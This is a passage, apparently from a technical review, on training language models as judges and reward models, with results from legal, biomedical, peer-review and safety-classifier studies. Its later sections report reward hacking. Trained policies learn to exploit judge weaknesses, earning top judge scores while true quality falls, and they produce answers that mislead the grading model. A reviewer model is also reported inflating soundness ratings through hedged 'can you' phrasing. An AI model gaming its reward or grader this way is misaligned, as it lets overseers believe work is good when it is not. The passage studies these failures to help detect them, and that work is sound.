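However, they rewrote the test pairs as well as the training pairs, so a model could gain accuracy by recognising rewritten text. They left the test answers in ContextualJudgeBench unchanged, so the 15.9-point gain there is better evidence of improved judgement. The legal test is also smaller than its 156 pairs suggest. Franzone and colleagues split the data by question, which prevents leakage but means that the pairs come from only about ten questions.

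### Did the scalar reward models have a fair chance?

Franzone and colleagues also tested a 2024 Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters and a scalar head. It got 46.3% of the ContextualJudgeBench pairs right. When the passages didn't contain the answer, it preferred the refusal in only 2% of pairs.

The study reports no legal training for the Skywork model, and ContextualJudgeBench isn't a legal test. The model trained with DPO, however, had learned from 1,600 pairs of the same benchmark, so its lead shows the value of relevant training data rather than an advantage of generative models over scalar ones. A fair comparison would train the Skywork model on the same 2,540 pairs.

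Two fine-tuned judges, Selene and the 8B Salesforce judge, scored 60.4% and 60.8%. The study groups them with scalar reward models, although both normally write verdicts. On each of the benchmark's eight parts, Selene's accuracy is within four points of that of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B. This suggests that the study scored Selene by the probability it assigned to the words of each answer, without having it write a verdict. The study did not test any frontier model as a prompted judge.

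DPO training carried over to American law in one case. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4%, while two Qwen models improved by less than three points. Before training, Ministral answered "Yes" almost every time. Training raised its accuracy from 0.3% to 74.2% on questions where the correct answer was "No", but lowered it from 100% to 60.7% where the correct answer was "Yes". On bar exam questions, none of the three models gained more than 4.3 points, which is within the margin of error for 117 questions.

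### Biomedicine: does accuracy tell the whole story?

In *Beyond Correctness*, de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues (2026) trained judges to choose the better of two answers to medical tasks. Answers can be partly right in two of the tasks: PICO, which involves listing the population, intervention, comparison and outcomes of a clinical trial, and MedCalc, which involves filling in a formula from a patient's notes. The other three tasks use multiple-choice questions.

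A program created the labels by altering answers, for example by deleting a phrase or changing a patient's weight, and scoring each version against a reference. The higher-scoring version became the correct choice.

De Oliveira and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with SFT on about 48,000 judgements by Claude Opus 4.6, keeping only those that agreed with the program. For reinforcement learning, they used about 27,000 pairs and rewarded correct verdicts. Each judge then saw every test pair three times, and the majority verdict counted:

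| Task | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning | SFT, then reinforcement learning | GPT-5 Chat (prompted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICO | 84% | 88% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| MedCalc | 65% | 71% | 57% | 75% | 80% |
| MedBullets | 69% | 72% | 63% | 73% | 93% |
| MedQA | 79% | 82% | 71% | 78% | 97% |
| PubMedQA | 79% | 83% | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| Average | 75% | 79% | 69% | 81% | 89% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored within a point of GPT-5 Chat on every task. The best trained judge matched both models on PICO and PubMedQA but trailed GPT-5 Chat by 19 to 20 points on the two exam sets, MedBullets and MedQA. This is probably because it is much easier to train a small model to recognise a good extraction than to teach it missing medical knowledge.

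Matching the frontier models on PICO also means less if the labels are poor. In one example, a trial compares two forms of the same drug. The reference lists both as interventions and leaves the comparison empty, so an answer loses marks if it names the second form as the comparison, as a doctor might. The reference also lists a single full stop as an outcome. The label for the pair depends entirely on whether an answer says "Turbuhaler" or "Turbuhaler device". A judge that learns to predict such labels learns the program's matching rule, which isn't the same as medical relevance.

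Reinforcement learning without SFT lowered accuracy on every task. This agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that SFT is a useful first stage but conflicts with the success of JudgeLRM, which skipped SFT. The biomedical study used only one base model because many of the Qwen models' outputs didn't follow the required format.

Accuracy does not distinguish wrong verdicts from unreadable ones, so de Oliveira and colleagues added two other measures. One is the share of errors in which the judge gave no usable verdict. SFT raised this share from 2.3% to 2.8% on average, even though accuracy improved. The share can rise simply because the judge makes fewer errors of other kinds. On MedCalc it rose from 5.5% to 6.5%, although the reported figures imply about 16 invalid verdicts both before and after training. On PICO it rose from zero to 4.5%, which is one invalid verdict among about 22 errors.

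The other measure, the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changed across three attempts, shows a conflict between accuracy and consistency. On MedQA, SFT raised accuracy from 79% to 82% but also raised the share of changed verdicts from 4% to 9%. Adding reinforcement learning brought that share back to 4% but lowered accuracy to 78%.

Pairs are also harder to judge when the two answers rank close together. De Oliveira and colleagues divided the PICO and MedCalc pairs by how far apart the answers ranked. The best trained judge got 90% right when the answers were far apart and 69% when they were close. GPT-5 Chat, a larger model, fell from 94% to 72%.

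### Scientific review: critiques instead of verdicts

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to find serious flaws in machine-learning papers. The model reads a paper and lists criticisms, without scoring the paper or recommending whether to accept or reject it. It therefore does part of a reviewer's job, but it isn't a judge in the sense of a model that gives verdicts.

The training data consists of 23,215 criticisms of 989 conference submissions, 62% written by human reviewers and the rest by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.4 labelled whether each criticism had correct premises and whether it seriously threatened a main claim of the submission. Only 27% met both conditions. To check the labels, three researchers rated 226 criticisms of seven papers. For the combined label, the researchers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.597 with one another and 0.624 with GPT-5.4's, so GPT-5.4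 agreed with the researchers about as well as they agreed with one another.

SFT trained Qwen3-4B to write the criticisms that met both conditions. DPO then added pairs of better and worse reviews. PaperCritic skips DPO and goes from SFT to reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines precision, the share of its criticisms that are sound and serious, with recall, the share of known serious flaws it finds. The figures are averages over 100 test papers:

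| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 11.3 | 29.6 | 11.2 |
| SFT, with or without DPO | 21–23 | about 26 | about 17 |
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (prompted) | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 (prompted) | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |

PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance, since the 95% interval (−0.8 to 12.6 points) includes zero. Its lead over Opus 5 is barely significant. Opus 5 finds many more of the known flaws than PaperCritic but also raises more objections that GPT-5.4 rated as unsound or minor.

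GPT-5.4 both labelled the training data and graded the tests, which favours a model trained on its labels. But PaperCritic's lead over both models grew to about 11 points when Gemini 3.8 Flash was the grader. Seven researchers each compared PaperCritic's and DeepSeek's reviews of one paper, and five preferred PaperCritic's. If the two were equally good, at least five of the seven would prefer PaperCritic's 23% of the time.

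These results measure how well a model writes criticisms, so they can't show whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning produces the most accurate verdicts. They also include no scalar reward model. After reinforcement learning, 72% of PaperCritic's criticisms contained the words "can you", compared with none after SFT. A request for evidence is harder to call false than a direct accusation, and GPT-5.4 more often rated criticisms as sound when they contained these words.

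The study does contain a fine-tuned judge, which supplies part of PaperCritic's reward. Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by SFT on about 16,300 of GPT-5.4's soundness scores and rationales. More than half of the criticisms in this data came from earlier versions of the reviewing model, so the judge had practised on the kind of text it would meet. They then measured how closely several judges' scores followed GPT-5.4's on 50 other papers:

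| Soundness judge | Correlation with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-14B, prompted | 0.11 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, prompted | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 0.41 |

SFT made the smallest model the best of the four, though its correlation of 0.41 is still modest. When Ryu and colleagues used the untrained Qwen3-4B as the soundness judge, the resulting reviewer had an F1 score of 19.7, compared with 45.1 with the fine-tuned judge.

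SFT on machine-learning papers made PaperCritic's base model worse at reviewing code, legal contracts and stories, but the final stage, reinforcement learning, raised its performance above the starting point on all three. On contracts, for example, the F1 score fell from 13.8 to 8.9 after SFT, then rose to 20.1 after reinforcement learning.

### Safety classifiers and the rules they have never seen

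Safety classifiers are the most widely used specialised judges. They label a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, and often identify the type of harm. *Llama Guard* (2023) trained a language model for this task on data collected under its own list of risks. The model performed about as well on OpenAI's moderation dataset as OpenAI's moderation tool, which had trained on data similar to that dataset. In 2024, Han and colleagues released WildGuard, which covers 13 types of harm and also detects whether a chatbot refused a request.

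Both work from a list of general harms, but companies have other rules. Air Canada had to honour refunds that its chatbot offered by mistake, and no standard list of harms includes refunds. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) trained a judge that reads a policy along with the conversation and decides whether the chatbot broke any of the rules.

To train DynaGuard, researchers wrote about 500 rules, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined those into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations for the policies. GPT-4o checked each conversation against one rule at a time, and a single violation made the whole conversation a "fail". Checking rules separately gives better labels than asking GPT-4o about a long policy all at once, which is the harder task that DynaGuard has to learn. On 743 deliberately difficult examples, human annotators agreed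 with the labels 92.6% of the time (kappa 0.85).

DynaGuard's training began with SFT on 80,000 examples, half from these policies and half from existing safety datasets. A third included rationales. A round of reinforcement learning followed. The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules appear in the training data. The figures are F1 scores:

| Judge | Average of six safety tests | DynaBench (new rules) |
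|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (prompted) | 68.8 | 60.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini (prompted) | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, verdict only | 79.6 | 72.5 |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 81.1 | 73.1 |

WildGuard beats both prompted models on ordinary safety tests but does far worse than either on new rules. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes the same problem in LlavaGuard, an image classifier that doesn't recognise harms outside its list. *GSPR* (2025) found that a new prompt format alone can cause errors. With the new format, Llama Guard 3, which has 14 predefined policies, could no longer name the right type of harm.

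An experiment with Qwen3-4B shows that the training data explains much of this weakness:

| Training | WildGuard's test | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| SFT on policy data, verdicts only | 53.2 | 75.9 |
| SFT with rationales and reinforcement learning, policy data | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| SFT with rationales and reinforcement learning, safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |

Training on ordinary safety data hardly improved the model's judgements under new rules, while training on varied policies nearly tripled its F1 score. SFT on verdicts alone was enough to produce this gain. Adding rationales and reinforcement learning helped only on WildGuard's test, whose standard safety categories were missing from the policy data. Some of the improvement on DynaBench may come from learning the task's format, since the 4B model scored far below the 8B model before fine-tuning.

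DynaGuard's explanations also helped another model correct its answers. When Ministral-8B retried answers using DynaGuard's explanation of which instruction each had broken, the share of answers that followed the instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. Feedback from Llama Guard 3 and two other safety classifiers brought no improvement.

A later test uses a stronger baseline than GPT-4o-mini, which was never a frontier model. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two openly available models that OpenAI fine-tuned to reason from a written policy. The test gives a model several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if every label is right. Fine-tuning raised the larger model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%, compared with 43.2% for the prompted gpt-5-thinking. The scores are low partly because of this strict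 rule. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies, with independent errors, would score 47%. On ToxicChat, a public set of conversations, gpt-5-thinking was slightly ahead, with an F1 score of 81.0 against 79.3.

Newer safety judges also check the actions of AI agents. *UniGuard* (2026) compares a 0.6-billion-parameter model with specialised classifiers for conversations, written policies and agents' use of tools. These classifiers use different labels, so the comparison reduces all their labels to "safe" or "unsafe" and can't show whether a judge identified the right violation.

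### Disagreement, scarce labels and changing standards

Experts in all these fields can disagree about the correct verdict, and an agreement rate can hide how much. Franzone and colleagues had four language models label whether the legal answers kept to the passages. Any two models agreed 84.3% of the time on average, but kappa was only 0.38 because they labelled 86% of the answers "fully supported". Kappa was 0.998 for whether an answer attempted the question. The legal pairs mostly depend on this easier distinction, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence that a judge can tell whether a legal conclusion goes beyond its source. Hoover and colleagues instead wrote test cases meant to be unambiguous. Their annotators agreed on all 25 cases they checked, but real policies will produce less clear-cut cases.

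Expert labels are also scarce. Lawyers, doctors and researchers could each label a few hundred examples, but the training sets in these studies had thousands, so language models or programs produced most of the labels. A small set of expert labels can show whether those labels are good enough, as the 226 criticisms did in the PaperCritic study. The biomedical study had no such check, so odd labels like those for PICO could go unnoticed.

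Developers with few labels can also skip training and give a model a written policy to apply. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends OpenAI's models of this kind for developers who don't have enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk. The models' technical report adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate. To save computation, OpenAI uses small classifiers to select the content that its own reasoning model examines.

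Standards also change. One of the rules in Hoover and colleagues' collection allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days. If a shop shortens this to 30 days, a judge that reads the policy only needs the number changed in the text, while a judge that learned the rule from past decisions needs retraining on new labels. *LiSA* (2026) points out that retraining a deployed safety classifier is often impractical, because failures are rare and only occasional user reports reveal them. It proposes keeping the classifier fixed and turning those reports into reusable guidance.

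A judge that checks whether passages support an answer is less affected by changes such as amended laws, because the new text can replace the old in the prompt. But the standard for what counts as support can also change, which leaves old labels outdated. When OpenAI tested its models on moderation data from 2022, it had to adapt one of its current policies to allow for changes since then. Developers who train a judge on past decisions should therefore record which version of the policy each decision followed, so that they can relabel or remove the outdated ones.

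## What happens when the judge's scores train another model?

A judge can do well on a fixed test and still be a poor source of rewards, because training leads a policy to write more of whatever the judge overrates. The judge's scores then keep rising while the answers get worse by a more reliable measure. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

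Suppose the developers of the citation checker use it to train the search assistant. The judge handles almost every claim well, but it always accepts claims with a particular unusual wording, even when the passage contradicts them. One claim in 10,000 has this wording.

Suppose a judge accepts every claim with a certain wording, whether or not the claim is true, and 1 in 10,000 claims has that wording. A test set of 1,000 claims has a 90% chance of containing no such claim, and a single one would lower the judge's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. But a policy that writes a million claims during training will use the wording about 100 times even if training doesn't encourage it, and the judge will accept it every time. If each training step raises the odds of the wording by 5%, it will appear in only about 1% of claims after 100 steps, but in half of them after about 190.

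Even a small scoring mistake by the judge can have a large effect on training. Suppose the judge gives seven answers to a question a score of 6 and overrates an eighth at 9. GRPO rescales the scores within the group, which turns the 9 into 2.65 and each 6 into −0.38. If the judge had given the eighth answer 6.1, the rescaled scores would be the same.

According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, developers typically see the training reward keep climbing, which makes the run look healthy, while results on other evaluations peak and then decline. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports an extreme case in which policies learned to get maximum rewards from a generative reward model while their accuracy on test problems was close to zero. A failure like this is easy to detect on maths problems because they have known answers, but researchers need some other standard for essays or advice.

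### A stronger model in place of people

People could provide that standard, but having them rate a policy's answers throughout training is expensive. The usual substitute is a reward model, an approach from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They chose one reward model as the "gold standard" and used it to produce preference labels for training other scalar reward models. They then optimised answers against the trained models and measured how the gold standard's scores changed.

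They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. For best-of-N selection, this depends only on N:

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

Choosing the best of 16 answers gives a KL divergence of 1.84, and choosing the best of 148 gives 4.0. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold standard's score follows

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

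reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how quickly the score rises at first, and β how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-N is 0.90 at N = 16, peaks at 1.00 around N = 148 and drops to 0.81 at N = 10,000. The trained reward model's score keeps rising as N increases.

Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the trained reward model, which made the gold score predictable. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment also varied the amount of preference data but produced no explicit law for that variable.

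Larger policies wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation. But they were no more resistant to over-optimisation than smaller ones, since their gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence. A KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point, raised the training reward at a given KL divergence but not the gold score.

### Judges that reason and judges that don't

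In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of experiment with fine-tuned judges. As their standard, they used gpt-oss-120b, which scored answers on a scale from 0 to 9 for a wide range of instructions. They trained the judges, Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on about 164,000 of these scored answers.

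The verdict-only judges learned the scores by SFT. The reasoning judges started with distillation, which here means SFT on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning as well as its scores. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

1 − (predicted score − correct score)² / 81

In the reinforcement learning stage that follows SFT, a prediction two points off earns 0.95, and an invalid score earns −1. This stage mainly fixed the format. It reduced the share of malformed judgements, such as those where the judge never stopped writing, from 5–10% to less than 1%. The reasoning judges therefore learned to judge mostly from SFT.

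Each judge then supplied rewards for training three policies: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. The reward was the judge's expected score, not the score it wrote. Training lasted up to 1,200 steps, during which gpt-oss-120b rated the policies' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

SFT made the verdict-only judges much better on the fixed test. The 14B model's agreement with gpt-oss-120b, measured by Krippendorff's alpha times 100, rose from 41.7 to 87.8. But every policy trained with a verdict-only judge was severely over-optimised by the end. Most received the maximum reward of 9 from their own judge while gpt-oss-120b's ratings fell. With a larger judge, gpt-oss-120b's ratings peaked higher and fell later, but neither a larger judge nor a KL penalty prevented the fall.

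When policies were trained with the 4B and 8B reasoning judges instead, the standard's ratings rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly. The 4B judge's agreement on the fixed test was only 85.9, below that of the 14B verdict-only judge, so developers relying on that test would have chosen the wrong reward for this standard. A 1.7B reasoning judge was too weak to have the same effect. Its policies' ratings peaked higher than those of policies trained with the 1.7B verdict-only judge, but still declined later.

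When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the high ratings came from answers that misled gpt-oss-120b itself.

Arena-Hard-V2, a popular benchmark with a different grader, would not have revealed the problem. In its creative-writing part, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6%, above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2%) and Gemini 2.5 (85.2%). The two Qwen policies scored lower than the Llama policy.

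The ratings therefore can't show whether reasoning judges lead to better answers. They do suggest that the reasoning judges had copied the standard more faithfully, including its weaknesses. If a policy exploits a mistake that only the judge makes, its score from the standard will fall, but if the standard makes the same mistake, both scores will rise. Developers who train a judge on one model's labels need to check the resulting policy with people or with questions that have known answers.

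### What made the reasoning judges different?

Liu and colleagues changed the judges in three ways to find out why the results differed so much. The agreement figures are again Krippendorff's alpha times 100:

| Judge | Agreement with the standard | Standard's ratings of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, verdict only | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, verdict only, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning, no distillation | 85.1 | Fell |
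| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, short reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Better than with short reasoning |
| 4B, full reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, full reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | High |

Skipping distillation lowered the 4B judge's agreement by less than one point, but policies trained on its scores were over-optimised much like those trained on the verdict-only judges' scores. Reasoning before the verdict was evidently not enough to prevent this. The judge also had to learn how gpt-oss-120b reasons, which fits the explanation that distilled judges pick up the standard's weaknesses.

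gpt-oss-120b also wrote a rubric for each instruction, which the verdict-only judge received both during its own training and when it supplied rewards. Rubrics raised the untrained 14B judge's agreement from 41.7 to 60.9 and the fine-tuned judge's from 87.8 to 89.7. Although 89.7 was the highest agreement in the table, the policies were still over-optimised.

Liu and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning by having gpt-oss-120b reason with low or medium effort, then trained new judges on the results. Judges trained on longer reasoning produced policies that the standard rated higher. The judge trained on short reasoning also had less training data, 125,000 examples compared with about 165,000 for the other two, so length may not explain all of its weakness.

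Three judges in the table have an agreement of about 86 but led to three different results. *SoliReward* (2025) gives a milder example from video generation, in which two scalar reward models were about equally accurate but one trained better policies. That model had learned from tied pairs as well as pairs with a winner, which kept the differences between its scores smaller. According to the study, these smaller differences made policy training steadier.

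Fine-tuning still matters for a judge that reasons. An untrained Qwen3 model used as a reasoning judge improved the policies very little.

Training with the reasoning judges also required a lot of compute. The policy ran on 32 A100 GPUs and the judge on another 32, and 1,200 steps took about 120 hours.

### Judges that check against a reference answer

A judge with a reference answer has a narrower task, which may leave a policy less to exploit. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained such a judge to reward answers to exam questions. The judge reads a question, the last step of the policy's solution and a reference answer written by an expert. It writes "Yes" if the answers match and "No" if they don't, or if the solution is unclear.

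The teacher, Qwen2.5-72B, provided the reward while a policy trained on 40,000 questions with four answers each. SFT on the resulting 160,000 verdicts turned Qwen2.5-7B into the judge. Because the policy kept changing as the data accumulated, the judge's training data included both early and late answers, some of them badly formatted, and so covered some of what a policy writes during training.

Su and colleagues then trained new policies, also with 7 billion parameters, on different questions. One baseline was a simple rule that rewards an answer if it contains the reference. The figures are the share of correct answers, with the same training algorithm in all three trained cases:

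| Source of rewards | School maths | College exams in many subjects |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Rule | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| 72B teacher | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| Fine-tuned 7B judge | 63.0% | 28.1% |

The small judge did about as well as its teacher. With the same algorithm, the policy trained on the fine-tuned judge's scores reached 62.5% on maths, compared with 62.7% for the policy trained on the 72B model's scores. SFT seems to have made the difference, because an ordinary Qwen2.5-7B used as the reward produced a policy that scored 58.8%.

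Using the probability of the judge's verdict as the reward, instead of the verdict alone, made little difference in maths. On the college exams it often helped, and in one case it raised the score from 27.3% to 31.2%. The reference answers for those exams are more varied, so more of the model's answers are borderline, and a probability can give these partial credit.

More training made the rule much worse as a reward, but not the judge:

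| Training questions | Maths, rule | Maths, judge | College exams, rule | College exams, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2% | 63.4% | 26.2% | 30.8% |
| 60,000 | 63.1% | 63.6% | 20.1% | 33.3% |
| 100,000 | 51.7% | 65.0% | 16.9% | 35.0% |

The rule's results look like over-optimisation, although Su and colleagues don't report whether its rewards kept rising. The judge also beat the rule by about ten points when the researchers trained and tested policies on two other collections of questions, so it was useful beyond the kind of exam it had learned from.

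The same 72B teacher also graded all these results. Its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's, with a kappa above 0.86 for maths and 0.88 for the college exams, so careless grading is unlikely to explain the gains. But the Arena-Hard result shows that a policy can exploit a weakness that several language models share, so both graders could agree and still be wrong. Grading a few hundred of the final policies' answers by hand would be a useful check.

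The citation checker can also check claims against the cited passage, but its task is harder because deciding whether a passage supports a claim takes more judgement than matching a final answer.

### What pairwise judging costs in training

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two. Liu and colleagues converted verdicts into scores by comparing every pair of answers to a prompt and rewarding each answer by its share of wins. As in best-of-N selection, this takes many more calls to the judge than scoring each answer once (28 instead of eight for eight answers).

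In their experiment, training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long and still led to over-optimisation. An 8B verdict-only judge chose the same answer as gpt-oss-120b 90.0% of the time, and an 8B reasoning judge did so 94.8% of the time. The policies trained with these judges followed the same pattern as in the pointwise experiments.

Pointwise judges are cheaper to use but usually need a score for each training answer. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, train a pointwise judge on pairs alone, as a Bradley-Terry model does. The judge reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score from 0 to 10. For each training pair, it scores the chosen answer four times and the rejected answer four times. A judgement of the chosen answer earns +1 if its score is above the average for the rejected answer, and −1 otherwise. The rule for the rejected answer is the reverse:

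| Answer | Four scores | Average | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 8, 7, 6, 5 | 6.5 | +1, +1, +1, −1 |
| Rejected | 7, 6, 5, 4 | 5.5 | −1, +1, +1, +1 |

When reviewers strongly preferred one answer, the scores have to differ by an extra margin to earn +1.

Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley-Terry probability of a correct ranking as the reward, but this made training collapse. Under this reward, as under the Bradley-Terry loss, a wider gap between scores always counts as an improvement, so the judge's scores moved towards the extremes. The simpler reward stops increasing once the order and margin are right.

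### Policies trained with both kinds of model

Liu and colleagues didn't train a Bradley-Terry reward model on gpt-oss-120b's labels, so we don't know whether one would have resisted over-optimisation for longer than a verdict-only judge trained on the same data, or whether any scalar model could have matched the reasoning judges' results. Su and colleagues' study has the same gap.

Song and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of model. They started from Qwen2.5-7B each time, used the same questions, and changed only the reward model. They tested the policies on parts of MMLU-Pro, whose questions have known answers, so a policy couldn't raise its score by misleading a grader.

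The original policy got 47.9% right. Training it with the 32-billion-parameter IRPM judge raised this to 54.0%, more than training it with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a Bradley-Terry model, or RRM, a pairwise judge. When IRPM averaged four judgements per answer, the policy reached 56.6% and also scored higher than one trained with RM-R1, another pairwise judge.

Training a larger policy, Qwen2.5-14B, on the IRPM judge's scores raised its accuracy from 53.3% to 65.0%. An earlier project reached 66.6% with four times as many questions by rewarding answers that matched a known solution. Evidently, a judge without reference answers can train a policy almost as well as rewards based on known answers, at least on exam questions.

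However, the comparison with Bradley-Terry isn't a fair test of the two designs, because the models also differ in base model and training data. The Skywork model is built on Gemma 2, from 2024, and IRPM on the newer Qwen3.

A fairer comparison was nearly available. To measure costs, Song and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model, RM-R1 and IRPM on the same Qwen3-32B base with the same data, then used each to train a policy. They report how long this took but not how good the policies were:

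| Reward model | Hours to train it | Hours to train the policy | Total | Scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 21 | 38 | 59 | 133 seconds |
| RM-R1 (pairwise judge) | 60 | 108 | 168 | 560 seconds |
| IRPM (pointwise judge) | 82 | 47 | 129 | 210 seconds |

IRPM takes longest to train, because the judge writes many judgements of every pair. A single policy run makes up for this by taking 61 hours less than with RM-R1, and using the same judge for a second policy saves another 61 hours. The Bradley-Terry model still takes much less time than either judge. It averaged 71.6% on fixed tests, compared with 77.1% for IRPM, but the experiments with gpt-oss-120b suggest that the more accurate model may not train the better policy.

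### Can a Bradley-Terry model be made harder to exploit?

A preference pair records which answer is better but not why, so a reward model can learn to reward length. One remedy is to add separate labels for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and verbosity. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a reward model on both kinds of label at once. It has the usual scalar head w, plus a second head W that predicts one score per quality. For hidden states h, the loss is

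L = −log σ(w · (h_c − h_r)) + ‖W h − a‖²

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss on a pair, and the second is the squared error between the model's predictions and an answer's quality labels a. If the labels are 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3.5 and 2, the second part is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. The two parts can use different answers. Both heads read the same hidden state, so training on the quality labels also affects the scalar head's input.

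Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested the jointly trained model as Gao and colleagues did, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. They trained 2-billion-parameter policies by reinforcement learning and also tried best-of-N selection with up to 405 answers. When the reward model's training data came from the same collection as the policy's prompts, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model showed the familiar pattern under reinforcement learning, in which its own score kept rising while the gold score rose slowly and then fell. With the jointly trained model, the gold score kept rising.

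They then trained the reward models on a different collection of pairs, so that the policy's prompts were unlike those in the reward models' training data. With reward models built on Gemma 2B, the joint method again did best. They used quality labels only for answers already in the preference pairs, so the improvement came from the extra labels rather than extra text. Training a separate model for each kind of label and combining their scores was less reliable. In best-of-N selection, this combination did worse than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because the model that scored separate qualities was weak.

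With reward models built on the larger Mistral-7B, even the ordinary Bradley-Terry model showed no clear over-optimisation on unfamiliar prompts, so over-optimisation evidently depends on the base model as well as the loss. The joint model still got higher gold scores.

Developers can ignore the second head once training is finished. The scalar head alone did about as well as the average of both heads, so scoring costs no more than with an ordinary reward model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues offer a partial explanation in the form of a proof. If the two kinds of label broadly agree, the average predicted quality of an answer is at least

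c × scalar score − ε

for constants c and ε. When c is positive, a high scalar score therefore guarantees a certain level of predicted quality, provided ε is small. This is a guarantee about the model's predictions, not about the answer. Both heads read the same hidden state, so an answer that misleads one may well mislead the other. The gold standard is also a reward model and could have weaknesses in common with the models under test, and the study includes no judge for comparison.
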